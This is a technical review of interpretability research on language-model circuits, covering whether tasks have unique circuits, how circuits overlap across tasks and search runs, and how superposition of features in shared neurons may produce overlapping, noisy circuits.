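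A language model can lower its loss by learning rules that give only approximate answers. If an answer could be any of 1,000 equally likely numbers, the loss is 6.9. A rule that narrows it down to 30 lowers the loss to 3.4. Several such rules together may be accurate enough that replacing them would barely lower the loss further. The Clock also combines partial information from several frequencies, but its network continued training until the remaining errors were tiny.

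The available comparison doesn't clearly support the argument that demanding exact answers would make a circuit tidier. Llama 3.1 8B added much more accurately than GPT-J, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for *a* + *b* explained Llama's behaviour less well. They suspect that Llama's different kind of MLP block is responsible. The two models differ in design as well as accuracy, so the result can't show whether demanding exact answers has this effect.

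### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that conventional training tends to produce disorder even when a network gives perfect answers. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one idea with several separate mechanisms, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

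Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so researchers can check every input and display each neuron's activity as an image. One network draws a skull, which nobody had set as a target. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and an algorithm made altered copies of the networks that drew them.

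Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers. They then gave the same design new random weights and trained it to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The two networks produced identical-looking pictures in different ways. Left-right symmetry appeared early in the Picbreeder network and continued through its layers, but it appeared only at the output of the trained network. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network distorted the picture.

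The researchers found the same contrast with two other pictures and in trained networks that used only ReLUs. They also checked whether the trained network, like the multiplication network, was orderly when described in other coordinates. They looked at different combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, but found no hidden order.

Three small picture networks are a narrow basis for a claim about language models. The Picbreeder networks were also unusual successes, chosen by people, and they started small and grew, so the experiment doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce fixed target pictures without human guidance. The networks it produced were larger than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.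 Kumar and colleagues also think that the order of learning matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like skulls, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time and might learn separate ways of adding for each.

Some evidence from addition fits this view. Kumar and colleagues cite the heuristics in language models and report that GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. They inferred separate mechanisms from its answers but didn't examine its internal parts. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean that it had learned either one general mechanism or more separate ones.

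The later findings about Llama count against the strongest version of the claim. If addition were thoroughly fractured, sums, months, weekdays and hours should rely on different neurons, but they share most of the same small group of neurons. The Clock also shows that gradient descent can produce an orderly circuit, though only after a long cleanup. Kumar and colleagues reply that this cleanup may depend on having just the right weight decay and amount of data, and that a better learning method might not need the cleanup.

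## Does each task have one circuit of its own?

Tasks in a language model rarely have their own separate circuits, and a search can return several different circuits for the same task. The amount of overlap between circuits depends on the unit of description. Unrelated tasks use many of the same attention heads and MLP blocks, but mostly different neurons inside those blocks. Two circuits for a single task can also share many nodes but few edges. They might be two mechanisms or two partial descriptions of the same one.

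### Shared parts across tasks

Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for indirect object identification and for naming an object's colour shared 78 percent of their attention heads. They took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026) start from this finding in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and point out that the shared heads might simply be ones that every task needs.

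To tell these possibilities apart, they compared six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task in copying colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's nodes by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and once with individual MLP neurons.

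The ranges in the table come from two different ways of ranking the nodes, called EAP-IG and RelP.

| Measurement | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that lies in the task's circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 27–29 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks use nearly the same nodes from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Ablating neuron circuits does damage that is much more specific to the task, except in indirect object identification, where it left accuracy unchanged. However, the neurons that recur across examples are only a small part of those used in any one example. In one model, Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of features that a separately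 trained network had extracted from the activations. These were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

Some of the overlap between circuits arises because the models have few MLP blocks and the circuits include most of them. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10 percent is 23 nodes. In the circuits that EAP-IG found in the two Gemma models, more than 93 percent of the nodes were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contained 21 of the 26 blocks would have to share at least 16 of them. Ablating that many blocks would also damage performance on almost any task, whichever task the circuit came from.

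Li and Subramani tested whether the nodes that belong to only one task's circuit are specific to that task. For each pair of tasks, they ablated the shared nodes and the exclusive nodes separately. The shared nodes mattered more than the exclusive ones for every task except addition, and ablating the exclusive nodes usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Ablating addition's exclusive nodes removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks. This fits the small group of addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in a larger Llama model.

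In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 nodes belonged to all six circuits: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that these parts do general work, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form, though they haven't yet analysed the MLP blocks. If so, a high overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. It also doesn't show that the circuits are inseparable, since different neurons in the same block can serve different tasks. The measured overlap also depends on whether nodes or edges are counted. Hanna and colleagues counted edges to get their median overlap of 0.11 between tasks.

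### Searching for a second circuit

Even if every task had its own neurons, a task could still have more than one circuit. Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives by giving every edge in GPT-2 small a switch and training the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. The search minimises a weighted sum:

loss = wrong answers from the circuit + number of edges + right answers from the rest of the model + overlap with earlier circuits

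The last term is new. It adds up the probabilities that the edges in an earlier circuit are switched on, which penalizes the search for every edge it reuses.

The two resulting circuits for indirect object identification had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with 96 in common, and both gave the right name every time. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is very small, though about twice what chance would give. Even without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by only 18.5 percent. Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search on a docstring task and several tests of grammar, where pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent and scored at least 91 percent.

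They conclude that GPT-2 contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. These would differ from backup heads, which take over after an ablation. But the model may instead have one mechanism with many interchangeable edges that a search can select from. Or the task may be poorly defined, so that a circuit can pass the test by doing something easier, or one label covers examples that the model handles differently.

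Chen and colleagues' measurements are evidence against two fully separate mechanisms. If the 1,289-edge circuit could do the task independently, it should still work after the 1,158-edge circuit is removed. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, yet accuracy falls to 46.2 percent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing the larger circuit instead gives 45.8 percent. The search had been trained to produce such failures, but they still show that no working copy remains after either circuit is removed. Perhaps the task depends on the 96 edges the circuits share, or perhaps the other edges in the model drown out what remains of the second circuit.

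### A circuit with three edges

A larger set of searches supports the idea that a few shared edges matter most. Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times and found circuits with an average of 929 edges. Together, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. A circuit of just those 11 edges gave the right name more than 90 percent of the time, so the circuits did have a common core, and their low overlap came from the hundreds of other edges in each. Chen and colleagues instead present the shrinking intersection as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

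Chen and colleagues picked out three of the 11 edges, which still scored 86.7 percent. These edges form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. Removing them from the larger circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3 percent.

The type of head involved may explain how three edges could identify an indirect object even though Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads. They had classified this head as one of GPT-2's two negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, no edge reaches the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it can only spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower a name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would lower "John" twice as much as "Mary",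 leaving "Mary" ahead.

This explanation is an inference from the wiring, and nobody has tested it. If it is right, the circuit counts names and skips the three stages that Wang and colleagues described. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to the right name and makes the model less likely to choose it. The search would therefore have used a head that normally opposes the right answer to build a method the model doesn't normally use. Any search that can switch thousands of edges on and off to get the right answer runs this risk, because the remaining parts receive inputs they would never receive in the full model.

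The accuracy criterion makes such shortcuts easy to miss. A circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if the difference is tiny and both names are very unlikely as the next word. Chen and colleagues also tried the search method Edge Pruning under two criteria. When the circuits only had to choose the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two of them was 0.064. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 0.340. On the docstring task, the lowest overlap was 0.109 under the first criterion and 0.344 under the second.

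Under the stricter criterion, the circuits for indirect object identification grew from an average of 320 edges to 499, but the number of edges common to every run grew much faster, from 35 to 226. Many of the alternative circuits therefore seem to exist only because the looser test accepts a rough imitation of the model. Chen and colleagues think instead that the stricter criterion forces the search to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task.

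The claim that no part of the three-edge path is essential also depends on how the task is defined. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed above 99 percent, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. When they searched for circuits that used none of the three edges, no circuit scored above 80 percent on the whole task. The search succeeded only when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, so that the answer was always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit for a single group could answer by position without detecting which name occurs twice, so its success doesn't show that the model has another way to identify indirect objects.

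### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that circuits should seldom be unique. It has four steps:

1. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to each logit. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the possible combinations of logits into small boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box and produce almost the same logits.
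3. If a box holds enough circuits, at least two of them have few edges in common.
4. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits don't change it, so both circuits answer correctly.

The number of circuits grows very quickly with the number of edges, which makes the conclusion plausible, but the proof has some large gaps. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount, whereas in a real model what an edge carries depends on the edges before it. Two circuits in the same box agree but could both be wrong, so the proof also relies on the assumption that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's.

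The counting argument also works only for small sets of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. Each logit in the comparison at least doubles the proof's upper limit on the number of boxes. With two names per prompt, 78 prompts are enough to raise this limit to 2¹⁵⁶, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a box. The argument could still hold if the logits on different prompts rise and fall together, since most boxes would then be empty, but this requires a further assumption about the model.

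### Several groups of neurons that change one answer

Experiments on individual neurons show more directly how a pass mark can allow more than one explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, the study selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases, the model then scored the intermediate answer ("Simba") higher than the final one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

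A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so the study could test them all. Usually a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes just one was. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B.

These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and very few pairs had a combined effect much different from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer leads by 2.0 and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.6. Any four neurons would then reverse the answer, so the group would contain three separate sets of four, even though all 12 neurons did the same thing. The number of sets would depend only on the size of the lead.

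The study's results fit this picture. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it had a larger one. The researchers chose the dividing line between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers are tentative. Chen and colleagues' accuracy criterion is a threshold of the same kind, and it too can turn many small contributions to one computation into a long list of sufficient circuits.

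### Different edges, same computation

Exchanging two circuits' inputs can help show whether they compute the same thing, which comparing their edges can't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a task that induction heads can perform. The prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five. The model has to predict the target. The study drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. It searched for a circuit three times for each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits.

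In the largest model, repeating the search for a circuit changed the result nearly as much as changing how common the words were. Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, while two searches on the same band gave circuits with an overlap of 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model uses different circuits for rare and common words.

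The study started with the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, then added the edges that seemed specific to one condition. If the added edges were specific to rare words, for instance, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own condition and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own condition. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

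In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of it, as they did in every model except the smallest. A strict intersection can therefore shrink and stop working even when the circuits share a mechanism, because each search may leave out a different useful edge. This makes Chen and colleagues' small intersection weaker evidence that there is no common mechanism.

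Evidence from the models' activations, which doesn't depend on the circuits, supports the same conclusion. When the study replaced the residual stream at the last word with one from a prompt in another band, the four larger models predicted the other prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time. Replacements from the same band worked equally well. So the models seem to represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words.

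A method that could not detect differences would also make all circuits appear interchangeable. To check for this, the study trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised in training. The first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. Seven networks learned both rules, and in six of these, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The same tests clearly distinguished the circuits for the two rules. Average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

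This makes interchangeable edges the best explanation of the copying results, though the two-rule networks separated their rules unusually sharply and the tests might miss a subtler separation. The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72 percent on rare words. The study attributes this to size, since the circuits for rare words had more edges. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for common words transferred better.

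Copying is also a simple task with a well-known mechanism, and the result may not hold for other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does not rule out that a model has several independent pathways, each sufficient for the task. Researchers would have to ablate the circuits separately and together to show that it does.

### Keeping an edge or keeping its source

Much of this variety is visible only when the evaluation keeps exactly the edges that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this edge-level evaluation. Under source-level evaluation, a node with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head can affect 50 later nodes and the search selects only one of those connections, edge-level evaluation ablates the other 49, while source-level evaluation keeps them.

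For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model was 12 percent at the edge level and about 97 percent at the source level, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model the gap was 22 points. These figures are for the common core, which is deliberately incomplete, and not for the full circuits. An incomplete circuit can look almost perfect because source-level evaluation restores the missing edges.

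Merullo and colleagues compared whole heads, as most researchers do when comparing circuits across tasks or models. Circuits that look alike at that level can still differ in their edges. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for indirect object identification each used about 4 percent of GPT-2's edges but around 70 percent of its nodes, and they overlapped by 4.1 percent in edges and 64 percent in nodes. A researcher who looked only at nodes would have concluded that the circuits were large and fairly similar.

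Edge-level evaluation is the stricter test of a claim about edges, but that doesn't mean edges are the natural unit for describing a mechanism. If many edges are interchangeable, a list of heads and their roles may describe the computation better than any one list of edges.

### One task, several kinds of example

Researchers may also group examples into one task even though the model handles them in different ways. Rai and colleagues tested this by making 32 variants of four tasks. For indirect object identification, they changed the number of people, rewrote sentences in the passive or replaced names with letters. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the expected noise.

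| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but this total is weak evidence about tasks in general because nearly three-quarters of the pairs come from the box task. The results differ sharply between tasks. The pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred every time, which agrees with the copying results in Pythia.

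The 86 one-way transfers are also weak evidence for separate mechanisms. A harder variant of a task may need everything an easier one needs, plus something more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two didn't work for three. This could reasonably be called a single mechanism that the model uses only in part for shorter sums.

In the box task, one variant can change gradually into another. Rai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B about objects at eight positions in a list. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that position and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily as the positions got further apart, to 0.41 between the first and last. Someone could divide these examples into two mechanisms or eight, or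 describe one mechanism that shifts with position.

The seven pairs whose circuits did not transfer in either direction are the clearest cases. Rai and colleagues grouped the examples by which edges mattered for each one, without using the variant labels. This mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Overlap alone would have been a poor guide to transfer, since the median was 0.45 for the seven pairs, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

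In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Franco and colleagues traced circuits for single prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The families of circuits they found for indirect object identification followed the sentence template, including the order of the names. A name mover head can keep its general role in every family while receiving different signals about which name to copy. Neither a shared head nor a difference in edges is enough to establish whether two circuits perform the same computation.

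The name order also allowed Chen and colleagues to find circuits without the three-edge path. Their mixture of templates may have combined two families that the model processes somewhat differently. Averaging over such a mixture can hide the difference, as in Rai and colleagues' combined circuit for addition and boxes, which was faithful to both tasks.

Finer labels would make some circuits cleaner, but a circuit for one template doesn't explain how the model identifies indirect objects in general. Even the seven clearest pairs only suggest that a model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, which requires two mechanisms that can each handle the same input, but their removal tests don't support it.

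## How does storing more features than neurons make circuits overlap?

A network that represents more features than it has neurons must use the same neurons for several features. This is called superposition, and it would make circuits overlap even when their tasks have nothing in common, because circuits that depend on different features would use the same neurons. Some circuits also overlap because their tasks share a step. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, uses many of the same neurons to add numbers and to count months.

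### Storing features in too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a network that only has to compress a list of numbers and recover it. The list x contains the values of n features. Each value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, then uses the same matrix to reconstruct the original:

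h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the m-dimensional space, and b is a bias, a constant added to each output. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

loss = sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions. With the ReLU, the features it represents depend on how often they are zero. Elhage and colleagues gave the network two dimensions and five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

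A simpler case shows why rarity matters. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂ and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both outputs are exact when only one feature is active. When both are active, each output falls short by the smaller of the two values. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, the average loss is p²/3. Dropping one feature and always outputting zero for it gives an average loss of p/3. Sharing the dimension therefore gives p times the loss of dropping a feature, which is much less when p is small.

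Importance matters because an extra feature also disturbs the one already there. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, adding it helps only when p is below about 0.18. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switched abruptly from dropping a feature to having it share a dimension.

This saving requires the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that any linear method of reading two features from one dimension leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained, while a ReLU recovers nearly all of that variance as the features become rarer.

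### Interference in the pentagon

The pentagon shows what the ReLU and the bias can remove. Its features are labelled A to E, in order around the pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so their directions have a cosine of 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and only A is active, with a value of 1, then before the bias and ReLU are applied, each of the other outputs equals the cosine between its feature's direction and A's. These unwanted values are called interference.

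| Active features | Applied to the outputs | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A | ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A | Bias and ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Bias and ReLU | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | Bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference without lowering A. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive interference too, but it would also lower A to 0.69. In the last three rows, every direction is 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, which brings A back to 1. Weak signals are still lost, because any value of A below 0.31 now becomes 0. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained used only a slight negative bias.

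Neither correction is enough when two features are active together. If they are neighbours, the network overestimates both. If they are A and C, they cancel each other, and the network outputs only B, which was not active. In a larger network, any circuit that reads B would receive a false signal whenever A and C were active together.

This happens less often when the features are rarer. If each is active 10 percent of the time, about 20 percent of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. If each is active 1 percent of the time, about 2 percent do.

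### Computing with shared neurons

For circuits to overlap, a network must compute with its features as well as store them, so Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features separately. When the features were often active, each neuron processed one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons processed several, and when each feature was active 0.1 percent of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

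In one of these networks, some edges existed only to remove interference. One neuron receives x₁ with weight 2 and x₂ with weight −½, and sends its activation to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. A second neuron lowers the second output enough that the final ReLU sets it to 0. A researcher tracing the circuit for the second output would find an edge from the second neuron, although that edge doesn't help compute the absolute value of x₂.

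In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a harder problem, the universal AND. Each input feature is either 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at once. For every pair of inputs, the layer must output whether both are 1. A single neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take 4,950 neurons.

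With random connections, a layer can check whether both inputs in any pair are active, using fewer neurons than there are pairs. In an invented example, a layer has 1,000 neurons, and each neuron has a one in ten chance of being connected to each of 100 inputs. Every neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. For any pair of inputs, about ten neurons are connected to both. If both inputs are 1 and all others are 0, the average activation of those neurons is 1. If only one of them is 1, the average is 0. A third active input would be connected to about one of the ten neurons and would raise the average by about 0.1, a small enough error to ignore. But with many active inputs, these errors would add up until the answer was unreadable.

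In this example, each pair's circuit has about ten neurons, and each neuron belongs to about 50 circuits. No neuron's role makes sense by itself, but the layer as a whole follows a simple rule.

A deep network also has to stop errors from growing from one layer to the next, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct them. They proved that a network d neurons wide can then imitate a sparse logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 neurons per layer, this would be a circuit about a million wide.

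Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems that includes the AND of pairs, computing m features requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Superposition can therefore greatly reduce the number of neurons, but it can't make the number of parameters much smaller than the number of features computed.

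### How many circuits fit into one network?

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the theory from logic gates to whole circuits. They found that the number of small networks, each doing its own job, that can fit into one large network depends on the total number of parameters in the small networks and not on the number of neurons. In August 2025 they added a note that some of the mathematics was wrong, though the main conclusion still held. In networks with several layers, noise would have grown much faster than they had calculated. A sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changed the construction to fix this.

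The sequel considers T small circuits, each d neurons wide, inside a network D neurons wide, with at most z circuits active on any input. Each circuit neuron is copied onto several network neurons, and two circuits can share at most one of the copies. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the largest number of circuits that fits is about:

T = D² / (z²d²)

Suppose the network is 10,000 neurons wide and each circuit is 10 wide. If every circuit had its own neurons, 1,000 circuits would fit. With superposition, the formula gives about a million if one circuit is active at a time, but only about 10,000 if ten are active at once. If 32 are active, the limit falls to about 1,000, so superposition offers no advantage. The superposition figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formula leaves out constants.

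The formula assumes that only a few circuits are active at once, that an inactive circuit outputs zero and is unaffected by small disturbances, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. It also assumes that the large network is a stack of plain layers without attention or a residual stream, and that circuits don't pass results to one another. According to the sequel, the limit may not hold directly if they do. Language models violate some of these assumptions, so the formula is at best a rough guide to their capacity.

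Inactive circuits are the main source of noise. In the first layer, active circuits spill some of their signal into inactive ones through shared neurons. The weights of an inactive circuit are still in the network, so in the second layer they act on the spilled signal and send part of it back into the active circuits. There are many more inactive circuits than active ones, and their small contributions add up. In the second layer, the noise relative to the signal is roughly:

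√(zTd² / D²)

With 10,000 circuits in the network above, this is 0.22 when five are active and 0.45 when twenty are. The noise also builds up over later layers, so a circuit that works in a shallow network could fail in a deeper one.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework by setting a network's weights by hand so that it performed many rotations. The construction worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. Under that condition, superposition is useful only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit, which is more than 1,000 neurons per layer for circuits of width 4. The tested networks were too small to leave much room for superposition.

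### What a recovered circuit should look like

If language models compute this way, the circuits researchers recover should have many weak edges, share neurons with unrelated tasks, and become noisier when more circuits are active.

The pentagon has five useful connections, each from a feature's input to its own output, and 20 connections between different features that are only interference. These 20 can't all be zero, because five directions in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so two layers with 100,000 features each have ten billion. A large share of those could be slightly different from zero only because of interference.

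*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such connections as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits across all prompts. They are less of a problem on a single prompt, where most features are inactive and their connections carry nothing. Avoiding these connections was the main motivation for attribution graphs, the single-prompt method that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit for one prompt can therefore be tidier than a circuit for every prompt, which has to include connections that matter only occasionally.

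Researchers have found circuits with hundreds or thousands of edges in GPT-2 small, but this doesn't test the prediction, because redundant parts or a poor search method could also produce that many edges. To test it, researchers would have to show that the weak edges connect features with overlapping directions and contribute nothing useful to the computation.

The sequel predicts that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the network's neurons, because any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. It also predicts that each neuron serves many circuits. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, which were mostly specific to their tasks, fit the first prediction.

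Shared neurons alone would not confirm the second half. The neurons that Llama uses for both sums and months perform the same addition in both cases, so sharing them helps the model. In superposition, two circuits share a neuron only because there are too few neurons, and each would work better without the other. Researchers could test for this difference by activating one circuit and measuring whether it disturbs the other.

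The theory also predicts that a circuit's errors will increase when a prompt activates more unrelated circuits, even if the task stays the same. So far, the support comes from calculations and constructed networks. The indirect object circuit's failures on romantic sentences in GPT-2 small are suggestive, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso didn't measure whether more circuits were active on those sentences.

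The constructions also suggest why a search can find several circuits for one task, since different groups of the neurons that compute an AND could each give the right answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the low overlap between their circuits to superposition, but their counting argument would apply equally to a model where every feature had its own neuron.

More direct evidence from trained language models is mixed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a study in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. This is encouraging because Hänni and colleagues' deep networks depend on error correction, but it doesn't establish that the models compute more functions than they have neurons. The sequel's construction also requires nearly all neurons to be inactive on any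 input, while about 20 percent of the neurons in GPT-2's MLP blocks are active. The sequel argues that two active neurons can cancel each other's response to noise, so low activity is a requirement of this construction and not of superposition in general.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't show that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that they also appear when features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, which doesn't require more features than dimensions. Some researchers also doubt that superposition is as widespread as this account assumes, based on findings from the image model InceptionV1 and newer language models.

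### Do trained toy models compute in superposition?

Superposition is supposed to explain why language models are messier than toy models, but most of the evidence for it comes from toy models. In many of these, researchers set the weights by hand, which proves that a solution exists but not that training would find it. Results from trained networks have been mixed.

The best-known dispute is about a network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 50 neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. The obvious approach is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest, which produces an average loss of 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

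Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an accident of the design. A residual connection carried the inputs around the neurons and mixed them slightly, so each target also contained small amounts of other inputs. The network lowered its loss by using this mixture. When the researchers reduced the mixing, the advantage shrank almost in proportion, and without mixing the network did no better than the obvious approach. When they moved a network trained with mixing to the task without it, the loss immediately rose to at least that of the obvious approach.

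In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error. Suppose a network with 100 inputs can make either an error of 1 on 50 of them and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The squared errors add up to 50 and 64, so squared loss favours the first option. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, which favours the second. Squared loss can therefore discourage superposition even when a network has fewer neurons than features.

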